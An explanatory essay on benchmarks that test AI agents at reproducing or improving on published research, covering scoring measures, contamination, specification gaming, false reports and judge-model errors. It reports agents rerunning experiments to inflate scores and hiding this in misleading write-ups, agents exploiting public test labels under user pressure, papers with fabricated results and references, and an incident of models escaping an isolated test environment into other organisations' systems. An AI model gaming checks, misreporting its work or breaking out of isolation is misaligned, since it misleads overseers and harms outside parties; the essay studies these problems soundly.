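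For many purposes, it is enough that the complete system works well. A company that forecasts demand for rides can use the agent's network without caring why it works, as long as the test was fair and next month's data look similar. Better systems also give later research stronger baselines. Anyone who proposes a faster alternative to FR-Spec can now compare it with the repaired version.

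## Tests in which the agent must replace or rediscover a paper's contribution

A test comes closer to testing a paper's method if the agent starts from the same baseline as the paper's authors. The plant scientists raised a baseline of 88.0% to 91.0%, so their contribution is that three-point gain. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure agents against such gains, and the best results range from beating the authors more than half the time to achieving 15% of their improvement.

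### The fraction of the gain

Let b be the baseline's score, p the published score and a the agent's score. The agent's fraction of the gain is

$$F = \frac{a-b}{p-b}$$

If an agent gets the leaf code without patch-pasting, adds an idea of its own and reaches 90.0%, then F = 2.0/3.0, or about 67%. An agent that changes nothing gets 0%, one that equals patch-pasting gets 100%, and one that makes the model worse gets a negative score. The relative gap used in *NatureBench* is −0.011 for this agent and −0.033 for the unchanged baseline, so it hardly separates the two.

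F is also the same whether computed from accuracy or error rate. With error rates, the leaf example becomes (10.0 − 12.0)/(9.0 − 12.0), which is again 67%.

Its weak point is the baseline. In the table, the agent always scores 90.0% and the paper 91.0%.

| Baseline | b | Paper's gain | Agent's gain | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older, weaker method | 80.0% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 91% |
| The baseline as published | 88.0% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
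| The same baseline after careful tuning | 90.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −100% |

A test's designer can therefore make the same agent look nearly as good as the authors, or as if it makes results worse, by choosing a different baseline. The measure is most informative when the baseline is well tuned and all three scores come from the same data and computing time, as in the other checks for a better method.

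Noise also affects F more than it affects the raw scores, because the paper's gain is usually small. If the three scores vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of F is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{p-b}\sqrt{1+F^2+(1-F)^2}$$

With σ = 0.5 points and a gain of three points, the noise in F is about 21 percentage points for the agent at 67%, so its idea could be worth anywhere from half of the paper's gain to nearly all of it. Five runs of each version would reduce the noise to about 9 points. If the paper had gained only half a point, a value of F from single runs would be close to meaningless.

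### Speed records

An early test of this type, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), is built from the records of the NanoGPT speedrun. In this hobby competition, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time, and they publish the script behind each record. The agent gets the script for one record and must match the speed-up of the next one, either without help or with hints that describe the change. If the next record cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine and a half, it has recovered 25% of the gain.

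Without hints, the agent has to think of the improvement as well as implement it. Detailed hints leave only the implementation, but the reasoning models of early 2025 still struggled with it.

Speedruns are still used as tests. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the task is to train a classifier on CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny photographs, as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an earlier human record mostly by training for less time, cutting the number of passes through the data from 10.5 to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable started from a newer, faster solution and added ideas of its own. Each score comes from 200 runs of the finished script, so luck should play almost no part in it. The experiments in most machine-learning papers take too long to repeat that many times.

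### Deleting the contribution from working code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) creates each task by taking a paper's released code and removing the part that implements the paper's contribution. In the leaf code, this would mean deleting the body of the function that pastes patches but keeping its name and the lines in the training script that call it. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the deleted code. It may edit only the files that held the contribution.

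The researchers run the paper's code themselves, so they don't depend on a published score that may come from a lucky run or different hardware. The agent can submit changes during the five hours and gets a development-set score for each one. At the end it chooses one submission, which the researchers test on cases the agent has never seen, such as new random seeds or database queries. Tuning to the development set therefore doesn't directly raise the final score.

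A run counts as "better" only if it meets the threshold for every metric on every hidden case. Each metric has its own threshold, based on measurements of the authors' code. For example, one task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the time that the authors' code takes, and it may be only very slightly worse on three measures of image quality.

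Passing is hard because a submission must meet every condition. If there were 20 independent conditions and a submission had a 95% chance of meeting each, it would pass only 36% of the time. Real conditions are not independent, but most runs that beat the authors' code on the task's overall score still failed at least one condition.

The scoring rule for another task, KV Compaction, shows how this can happen. The agent has to compress the memory that a language model keeps of a long article, and the model then answers questions about the article. If A is the share of correct answers and r is the agent's speed relative to the authors' code, the score for an article is

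$$A\,(0.75+0.25e), \qquad e=\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\big(0,\;0.5+\tfrac{\log_{10} r}{6}\big)\Big)$$

with a deduction if the compressed memory is larger than theirs. Suppose the authors' code gets 82% of the answers right. Its own r is 1, so its score is 0.82 × 0.875 ≈ 0.72. An agent whose version is ten times as fast but gets only 80% right has a score of 0.80 × 0.917 ≈ 0.73. It wins on the score but would fail on accuracy if the threshold didn't allow a drop of two points.

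### How often agents beat the authors

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each of 48 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. Sixteen of the 48 tasks were not passed by any agent.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard covered 20 models by early December 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon passed 26 tasks each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. No other model passed more than 11. With 48 tasks, an agent's number of passes has a standard error of about 3.4, so the order of the first three or four is uncertain, but the drop from 22 to 11 is probably real. Faisal estimates that testing Opus 5.5 on all 48 tasks cost about $1,400, or $50 for each task it passed.

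Only 9 of the 48 tasks are about machine learning itself. Another 6 are about software that makes machine learning run faster, such as SVG-EAR, and the other 33 range from databases to cryptography. Mang and colleagues don't break the pass rate down by field, so all 28 of Opus 5.5's passes could have come from those 33 tasks. The 58% pass rate is therefore good evidence about computer science in general but much weaker evidence about AI research.

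The pass rule also doesn't measure how large an improvement is. An agent that achieved 95% of a paper's gain fails, just like one that achieved nothing, and a run that barely beats the paper's result counts as much as one with a new idea. Mang and colleagues found such an idea only by reading the submitted code. The task was private information retrieval, in which someone reads one entry of a database without the server learning which one. In the original paper's method, every reply includes a value for each group of entries, although the reader needs only one of these values. Requesting only that value would reveal to the server where the reader had looked before.

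Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums. The reader's values can disagree with the server's in only two groups, and the reader knows which two, so two checksums are enough to work out the two unknowns. Disk arrays use the same construction to recover the contents of two broken disks. Faisal reports that the checksums made lookups 27% smaller, but also writes that agents in this test rebuild known contributions and don't invent new ones. The checksums seem to be a counterexample, since they apply a known technique where the authors had not used it, and a lot of human research does the same.

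Some winning solutions have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. On a task about a circuit that sorts network packets, Opus 5.5 produced the fastest design by moving counters out of memory and into registers, which are quicker to reach. But its circuit is among the largest and can't handle queues as big as those the original was built for, so a network engineer might well prefer the original.

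No agent passed the SVG-EAR test. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by measuring an error that the paper's method only predicts. It generated every test clip faster than the paper's method and was more accurate on average, but two clips missed the limits on image quality. The attempt therefore counts as a failure, although most people would consider it an improvement on the paper.

### Inventing a method under controlled conditions

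*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 machine-learning tasks. The agent can change one component of a working system, such as the loss function or the optimiser, while the rest stays fixed. It sees the complete code of at least three existing methods for that component, including the best one the researchers could reproduce, so recalling a known method is unlikely to be enough to win.

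Several controls are meant to ensure that a gain comes from the method:

- **Fixed training conditions:** the number of passes through the data and similar settings stay within set ranges for everyone.
- **A limit on model size:** the grading program rejects a model with too many parameters.
- **At least three settings:** the method has to work on different datasets, environments or model sizes, with several seeds where results are noisy.
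- **Verified baselines:** each existing method has to reach its published performance inside the same restricted code. If it doesn't, the researchers revise the task.

When the original experiment is too expensive, they scale it down, but only if the existing methods still rank in their published order. This rule is sensible because some ideas help only small models, but it can't guarantee that the agent's new method would hold the same rank at full scale.

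Without the limit on model size, average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents beat the best human method just by submitting a larger model.

The scores are not quite fractions of the gain, although they also start from a baseline. For a metric with a best possible value, Lyu and colleagues use

$$s = 100\left(\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\max}-x_{\text{worst}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where x is the agent's result, x_worst is the result of the worst existing method, and γ is set so that the best existing method gets 50. For the leaf paper, take 88.0% as the worst, 91.0% as the best and 100% as the maximum. The best method has covered a quarter of the distance, so γ = 0.5. An agent with 90.0% then scores 41, and one with 88.3% scores 16, although it has achieved only a tenth of the gain. Small improvements therefore earn a lot of credit in this example.

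The researchers combine the scores from different settings by taking their geometric mean. Scores of 60, 60 and 5 give 26 instead of the ordinary average of 42, so a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing well in the others.

Each agent could take 20 actions and run three tests before choosing its final version. The table gives the average score after the first test and at the end.

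| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best existing human method | | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because different methods do best on different metrics and settings. All five agents averaged below it, but at least one agent beat the human methods in 4 of the 12 areas. Three agents did so in optimisation and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods scored 41.3. The best agent was furthest behind in scientific applications, where it scored 34.4 against 43.3 for the human methods.

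These models date from early 2026, and they were allowed only three tests, which is very few for research. Agents from December 2026 would surely score higher. But Lyu and colleagues also gave the agents more resources, with disappointing results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, more attempts and more rounds of experiments raised scores on simpler tasks but soon stopped helping. On a harder task, the best score stayed below the strongest human method. In another experiment, a program repeatedly altered and selected solutions with two of the three settings visible. Scores held up or improved on the visible settings but fell on the hidden one.

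Most agents also did worse when given more freedom. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents spend the computing time of two full-size runs as they liked, for instance on many small trial models. Human researchers do roughly the same when they don't have enough computing time to test every idea at full size. Four of the five agents did worse, and only GPT-5.4, which used little of its allotted time, improved. Choosing which experiments to run seems to be a separate skill that these models lacked.

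Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had seen and presented the result as new. These recombinations rarely beat the best method on the list. Genuinely new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should help.

### Rediscovering self-distillation

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a much more open task in InnovationEval, which is summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agent has to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. The agent's technique is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention that the first two models tested had never seen.

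In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a signal that the attempt failed. SDPO also uses the error message. The model processes its attempt again with the message included in its input, and training moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones. The name refers to the model acting as its own teacher.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as the baseline, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Sol did better, achieving 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

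The comparison depends heavily on when the scores are measured. Suppose the baseline scores 40 and SDPO reaches 60 after ten hours. An agent's method that reaches 47 after twenty hours appears to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain. But if it had reached only 43 after ten hours, it had achieved 15% of the gain in the time SDPO needed.

Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

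When their ideas didn't work, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck could raise their best score. They reasoned in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training).

Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its final write-up only in passing and for only some metrics, and Sol left them out. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye call the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue. For anyone who wants to use such agents, a misleading write-up is nearly as bad as a false number, because a person has to check everything before relying on it.

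Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but didn't name the paper as its source. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO, gave up after several bad experiments, and presented another change as its main novelty, although that change added little to the score.

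Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the agents matched SDPO's published result, whether they had memorised the method or could read it. As in the first speedrunning tests, coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

### Rediscovering a finding

A paper's contribution can also be a conclusion, in which case there is no baseline and the fraction of the gain can't be calculated. FIRE-Bench has 30 tasks of this kind and uses an F1 score to compare the agent's claims with the paper's. If the plant scientists had studied when patch-pasting works, they might have reached four conclusions, for example that it helps most with diseases that cause small spots. An agent that gets only the question and draws five conclusions, three of which match, has an F1 score of 6/9, or 67%. It loses credit for the conclusion it missed and for its two extra ones. An extra conclusion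 could still be true, since the scientists may not have noticed everything in their data.

### Why the results differ so much

The three main tests of invention differ in what they give the agent and how quickly it learns whether an idea works.

| Test | Starting point | Feedback | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierCS 2* | Working code with a marked gap | 3 to 100 scored submissions | Beat the authors on 28 of 48 tasks |
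| *MLS-Bench* | Working code and at least three rival methods | Three tests | 36.0, against 42.6 for human methods |
| InnovationEval | A baseline training method | The agent's own experiments, within 3,000 GPU-hours | 15% of one paper's gain |

An agent can learn a lot about a missing method from the code around it. In SVG-EAR, the deleted routines average each cluster of data, choose which pairs of clusters to compute exactly, and estimate the rest. Their names and the code that calls them remain, so the agent can infer the outline of the method without having to devise it. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the agent must itself decide which part of training to change.

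Fast feedback also helps agents. Most database tasks in *FrontierCS 2* allow 100 scored submissions, and a program that runs in minutes lets an agent discard bad ideas quickly. Eight of the nine machine-learning tasks allow only three to eight submissions, mostly because training takes time on expensive chips. Agents probably pass a smaller share of the machine-learning tasks than the 58% they pass overall.

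It also matters whether the direction is already known. Several papers behind *FrontierCS 2* are at least five years old, one of them from 2008, and cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned about them in training. Research code can also usually be made faster, so an agent can beat it through better engineering without improving the idea. *MLS-Bench* makes it harder to succeed through either recall or engineering, so even equally capable agents would probably score lower on it. The agents tested also differed in capability, since Lyu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and Mang and colleagues used Opus 5.5.

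Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report an even higher success rate in *ScientistTwo*. Google's research agent of the same name improved on the published result for 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, by 25.2% on average. That percentage is relative to the published score, so it isn't comparable with Epoch's 15%, which is a share of the gap between a baseline's score and a paper's. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the numbers and checked that each written method matched its program. These checks guard well against the kind of write-up that Epoch received, but they don't distinguish a better method from more tuning or more computing.

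Finally, InnovationEval covers only one paper, SDPO. Agents that could match the contributions of half of all recent papers would still fail on a randomly chosen paper half the time, and SDPO may be harder to match than most. InnovationEval's results are convincing about what went wrong in these attempts, because people read the transcripts and checked the claims, but they are very weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed on other papers. Epoch plans to repeat the test with more papers.

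## Memorised answers, shortcuts and false reports

GPT-6 Astra's high score in Epoch's test was weak evidence that it could invent a method, because it had probably read about SDPO in training. Other agents exploit a weakness in the measurement to raise their score, or claim a result that their experiments never produced. Memorised answers, shortcuts and false reports can each make an agent appear to have reproduced a result when it hasn't done the research, and a defence against one usually doesn't prevent the others.

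### Remembering an answer or a method

Contamination is the presence of a test's paper, code, data or answers in the material a model trained on. Suppose that material included a web page with the plant scientists' test photographs and their labels. If the model remembers a share c of the labels and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

With a = 88%, the accuracy of the baseline, remembering a quarter of the labels is enough to reach the published 91%.

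Remembering patch-pasting is different, because a human specialist who had read the paper would use the method too, and most people would call that expertise. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior access as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure, so the same memory can be harmless in one test and invalidate another. PaperBench gives the agent the paper anyway, so knowing the method in advance is only a small advantage, although an agent that remembers the paper's original code could fill gaps in the text without noticing them. In a hidden-method test, recalling patch-pasting shows useful knowledge but not the ability to devise a method, and in a test of invention it means the result no longer measures invention.

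Researchers can rarely check for contamination directly because most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out. They can instead compare a model's scores on a public test with its scores on an equivalent test that it cannot have seen. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built such a test for part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They wrote new questions by hand and checked them against the originals in four ways. Language models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets, and the questions had to be similar in meaning. A trained classifier and human reviewers also had to be unable to tell the sets apart. When people tried to pick out the new question among three, they succeeded in 31% of cases, compared with the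 33% expected from guessing.

Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5. The new questions could still be slightly harder, since the comparison with older models had a margin of error of up to 8 points. Scores on short factual questions can evidently be greatly inflated, but a coding agent has to do much more than recall a sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports drops of up to 8% on another rebuilt test, which covered school arithmetic.

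The evidence for coding tasks is less clear. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models could name the files a programmer would have to change to resolve a software issue, given only the project's name and a description of the issue. Each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified was paired with a similar issue from the same project that was not in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's ten-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison issues were also public, so the models may have remembered some of them too, in which case the gap would understate the effect of memorisation. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting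 results on it in February 2026, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts in a chapter on contamination.

*FIRE-Bench* compares agents' scores on research tasks based on findings published before and after a model's training cutoff. An agent with GPT-5 had F1 scores of 61.8 on older tasks and 61.6 on newer ones at the easy level, 38.6 and 31.7 at the medium level, and 18.2 and 22.5 at the hard level. Older papers gave no consistent advantage, but there are only 40 tasks and the scores vary so much that the comparison could easily miss an advantage of several points. Models do seem to recognise older tests. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, across six models, a statistical signal of memorisation was 5 to 15 points weaker for tests newer than the training cutoff. The signal measures how familiar a model is with a test, and a model can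 be familiar with a test without scoring much higher on it.

### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Papers newer than the model | Training on the paper | Earlier papers may contain the same idea, and the next model may have read this one |
| Papers with no released code | Recalling the authors' code | The model may know the text, or code that other people wrote from it |
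| No web access | Looking up the answer during the test | The model can still remember it, or find it in the task's own files |
| Hidden source | Recalling the paper from its title | A well-known dataset may identify the paper |
| Private test labels | Training on the answers | The model may know the method or the material behind the questions |

Using new papers is the strongest defence against memorised answers, but it takes the most work to maintain, because some of the papers stop being new each time a model is released with more recent training data. If test builders choose papers without code, they can't run the original code to check that the published score is attainable.

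Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set blocks only one of five ways a test can be compromised. A model may also have trained on the documents behind a question, on reports of a later event that settled it, or on many other questions built the same way, or it may find the answer during the test. In their audit of 38 documents that report test results, only 5% fully described any controls against direct exposure to the answers, and none covered all five routes.

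*NatureBench* hides its source papers, but the models of 2026 may have read them in training. Memory of the papers was probably not the main reason for success, though, since few successful runs followed the paper's approach. Remembered data is harder to rule out because the datasets come from public repositories. *NatureBench* also acknowledges that on a few tasks an agent might read part of the answer from its input files.

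Blocking the web matters because answers are easy to find online. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks; 7 led directly to the accepted solution and another 23 led to part of it. They also audited nine combinations of test and agent on a public leaderboard, and could not rule out exposure in training, look-ups during the test or leaks through the harness for any of them. On CORE-Bench's hardest level, agents could have looked up answers, but Yang and colleagues could not establish whether any had. In the later study of that benchmark, GPT-5.4 did search the web for a paper's results.

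Blocking a model's connection to outside systems does not guarantee that it stays isolated. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. The developers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. One incident does not show how often this happens.

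Test builders can also compare an agent's solution with the original. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a software engineering test, reports that agents' successful test suites typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference version, so the agents were evidently not reciting it. However, this comparison would not detect an agent that remembered the idea and wrote its own code.

### Raising the score without doing the task

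Specification gaming means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) measured how often agents do this when trying to improve published results. The researchers started with about 380 papers from Papers with Code and had people check each repository for 15 to 20 minutes. They kept 48 whose training would start on one graphics card and finish within 24 hours. The code is otherwise unchanged. The agent receives the paper, code, data and published score, and has to beat that score.

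The researchers ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses. Modular is a fairly standard tool-use loop, while ARG, their own design, explores several solutions and backtracks when one fails. Each agent had either four runs of six hours per task or two runs of twelve hours.

| Model and harness | Success, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
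| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 did much better with ARG, but any improvement on the published score counts as a success, however small. The test does not first rerun the original code to see how much its score varies. If an unchanged method beat its published score half the time, an agent could succeed in half its runs without improving anything. This variation can't fully explain the results, since GPT-5 with ARG improved scores by about 10% on average, but most of the gain came from a few tasks. In every set-up, the five tasks with the largest gains supplied at least 58% of the total improvement, and in six of the eight set-ups the median task showed no improvement.

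Moukpe and colleagues checked for gaming with programs that look for made-up results in the code and for traces of real training, such as saved models and logs. Language models also read the code and the record of the run. The audit flagged nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's twelve-hour runs with Modular, but none of the 576 runs with ARG. The harness seems to matter a lot, though nobody tested which part of ARG is responsible. The researchers also didn't measure how often their audit misses gaming or flags honest work. A harness that saves complete logs would set off fewer of these checks even if the agent behaved no better.

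Both models date from 2025. *NatureBench* used newer models, and a judge model reviewed each run afterwards. It rejected 34 of the 1,062 scored submissions from 12 agents, for reasons including fabricated output, recovered answers and skipped training. Thirteen of the 34 came from GPT-5.5, and none came from Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. These decisions can change the ranking, because GPT-5.5 finished only three matches behind Opus 4.7 and would have passed it with four more accepted matches. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the Opus models, so a second judge from another company would make the result more convincing.

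User pressure also affects how often agents take shortcuts. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks, with the labels for a public test in the agent's folder. A simulated user saw only the public score and demanded a better one for up to 30 rounds. The researchers also kept a hidden test. They call a run exploitative if the agent used the public labels to raise the score without improving the model. By their main count, 403 of 1,326 runs (30%) were exploitative, including at least one on every task, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462.

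The rate was 61% for the GPT models, 27% for the Claude models and close to zero for the Llama models. Agents that did better on the hidden test also exploited more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Better agents may notice sooner that the labels are useful. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached 100% on the public test but only about 81% on the hidden one, so a hidden test exposes this kind of shortcut.

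Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, for 12 runs per setting.

| Pressure from the user | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Low (polite encouragement) | 25% | 19.7 |
| Medium | 58% | 8.2 |
| High (the setting in the main experiment) | 75% | 4.1 |
| Very high (insults) | 42% | 12.2 |

The drop under very high pressure is only four runs out of 12 and could be chance, but the rise from low to high pressure is probably real. The overall rate of 30% therefore applies to an impatient user who never looks at the code. The standard prompt also didn't forbid using the labels. When the researchers explicitly forbade it, the exploitation rate fell from 100% to 8%, or one run in 12. A milder reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test only reduced it to 75%. An explicit ban is easy to add and useful for anyone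 who works with these agents. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a control in a formal test, because the result would then depend on whether the agent obeys.

### Reports that the experiments don't support

An agent can also run honest experiments, or none, and then write a false report. About half of the successes that agents claimed in RECLAIM were unfounded. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder task, in which agents choose a research question and write a whole paper. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 in all. An automatic reviewer graded the text of each paper. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers checked each paper against these files by hand.

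| Agent | Score, text only (of 10) | Score with code and logs (of 10) | Paper doesn't match the experiments | False references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to the ICLR conference, which got 5.42. The scores fell once the reviewers could also see the files, and Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. The mismatches between the papers and the files include invented results, comparisons with methods the agent never ran, and settings in the text that differ from those in the code.

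The comparison with people is incomplete because nobody reviewed the human papers together with their code. Some of those papers would probably lose points too, given the discrepancies that Iversen and colleagues found in NeurIPS papers. The comparison between the agents is more reliable because all three worked under the same conditions. Codex's rate is low partly because its papers were less ambitious. It often presented its work as a pilot study, and 41% of its papers had too few experiments to support a firm conclusion.

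*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems summaries of the hypotheses, experiments and findings of eight award-winning ICML papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which 37 were long enough for review, and automatic reviewers accepted 10. Three people then read each of these 10 manuscripts, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

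The rate for one system, CycleResearcher, was 33%, the lowest of the four systems with accepted papers. But CycleResearcher doesn't run experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. The human reviewers judged the manuscripts, and *MLReplicate* did not validate the experiments behind them. When the text is fluent, even experts who know that a machine wrote it can miss the absence of an experiment. The 59% may therefore be too low for these systems. They mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

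The best defence against false reports is to ignore the agent's summary and trace each number back to the run that produced it, as Hans and Bilionis's workflow does. This catches results with no experiment behind them. The auditor also has to read the records of the other runs to catch an agent that repeated a real experiment until it got lucky, which is what Epoch found in InnovationEval.

### How judge models are wrong

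People can't read every log, so most of these tests rely on a language model as a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the share of correct work it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect work it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the expected rate after judging is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If a judge is right about 90% of successful reproductions and 90% of failed ones, an agent that really reproduces 10% of papers scores 18%, because the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of its many failures. An agent that reproduces 90% scores 82%. The judge's errors make weak agents look better and strong agents look worse, and running more tasks doesn't remove this bias.

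If researchers know how accurate the judge is, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This correction turns the 18% back into 10%, but evaluators have to estimate the judge's accuracy from a sample that people have graded. If that sample contains 50 failures and the judge rejects 45 of them, its specificity is 90% with a standard error of about 4 points. The corrected rate would be 5% if the specificity were 86%, and 14% if it were 94%. A small validation sample can therefore add more uncertainty than the test itself.

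Some judges are much less accurate than this. Zhang and colleagues gave the automatic reviewer 200 human papers with known decisions. Its reviews favoured accepting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. Since ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, this reviewer would accept about 60% of all submissions, and most of those would be papers that ICLR had rejected. Its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

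A paper's grade can depend heavily on who judges it. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one evaluation in which the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to the human original ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the judge model. In another, language models gave papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In a sample of only ten papers, the automatic reviewers in *MLReplicate* agreed fairly well with people on soundness (a correlation of 0.77) but only weakly on the overall rating (0.29).

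Judges do better on narrow questions with evidence in the files, such as the individual requirements in PaperBench. Chen and colleagues' judge decided whether an agent's code exploited the public labels in a given round. It agreed with the human majority on 197 of 214 rounds, missed exploitation in 15 and raised false alarms in 2.

Chen and colleagues count a run as exploitative if the judge flags any of its rounds, so even rare false alarms can add up. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per round, the judge would wrongly flag 26% of honest 30-round runs. Their results suggest that the real rate is much lower, since one of the Llama models had no flagged rounds in any of its 102 runs. However, another model's more complicated code might be easier to misread.

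Validation is only useful if a judge or scoring program can fail it. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic scorer to detect whether models reproduced lines of the original solutions from memory. Two people checked a sample of its results and could not confirm that it caught enough real cases. Both of the DeepSeek detections in the sample were false alarms. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from its scores.

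A judge can also be more accurate for some agents than for others. Suppose two agents each reproduce 10% of papers, and the judge accepts 90% of each agent's successful reproductions. If the second agent writes more convincing reports, the judge might reject 95% of the first agent's failures but only 85% of the second's. The first agent would then score 13.5% and the second 22.5%. To detect this, people have to check random samples of both accepted and rejected runs from each agent.

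## What these tests imply about automating AI research

A score that survives every check for memorised answers, shortcuts and judging errors is still only a result about reproducing papers. Many people follow these scores to find out something else, namely how soon AI could do AI research by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The argument that high reproduction scores bring this close needs three premises:

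1. The tests measure the skills that go into published research.
2. Those skills carry over to problems whose answer nobody knows.
3. Those skills make up most of what limits the speed of research.

### Which research skills the tests cover

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt to list everything that people at a leading AI company do to develop a model. It has over sixty tasks in six categories. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The table compares the categories with what tests of coding agents usually require.

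| Category | Example | Covered by reproduction tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which project gets more computing time | No, the test's builders choose |
| Design | Thinking of patch-pasting | Only in hidden-method and invention tests |
| Build | Writing the training code | Yes, except in reruns |
| Run | Training the model and dealing with crashes | Yes, but usually on one or a few chips |
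| Analyse | Working out why a score is low | Partly |
| Communicate | Telling colleagues what to do next | Hardly at all |

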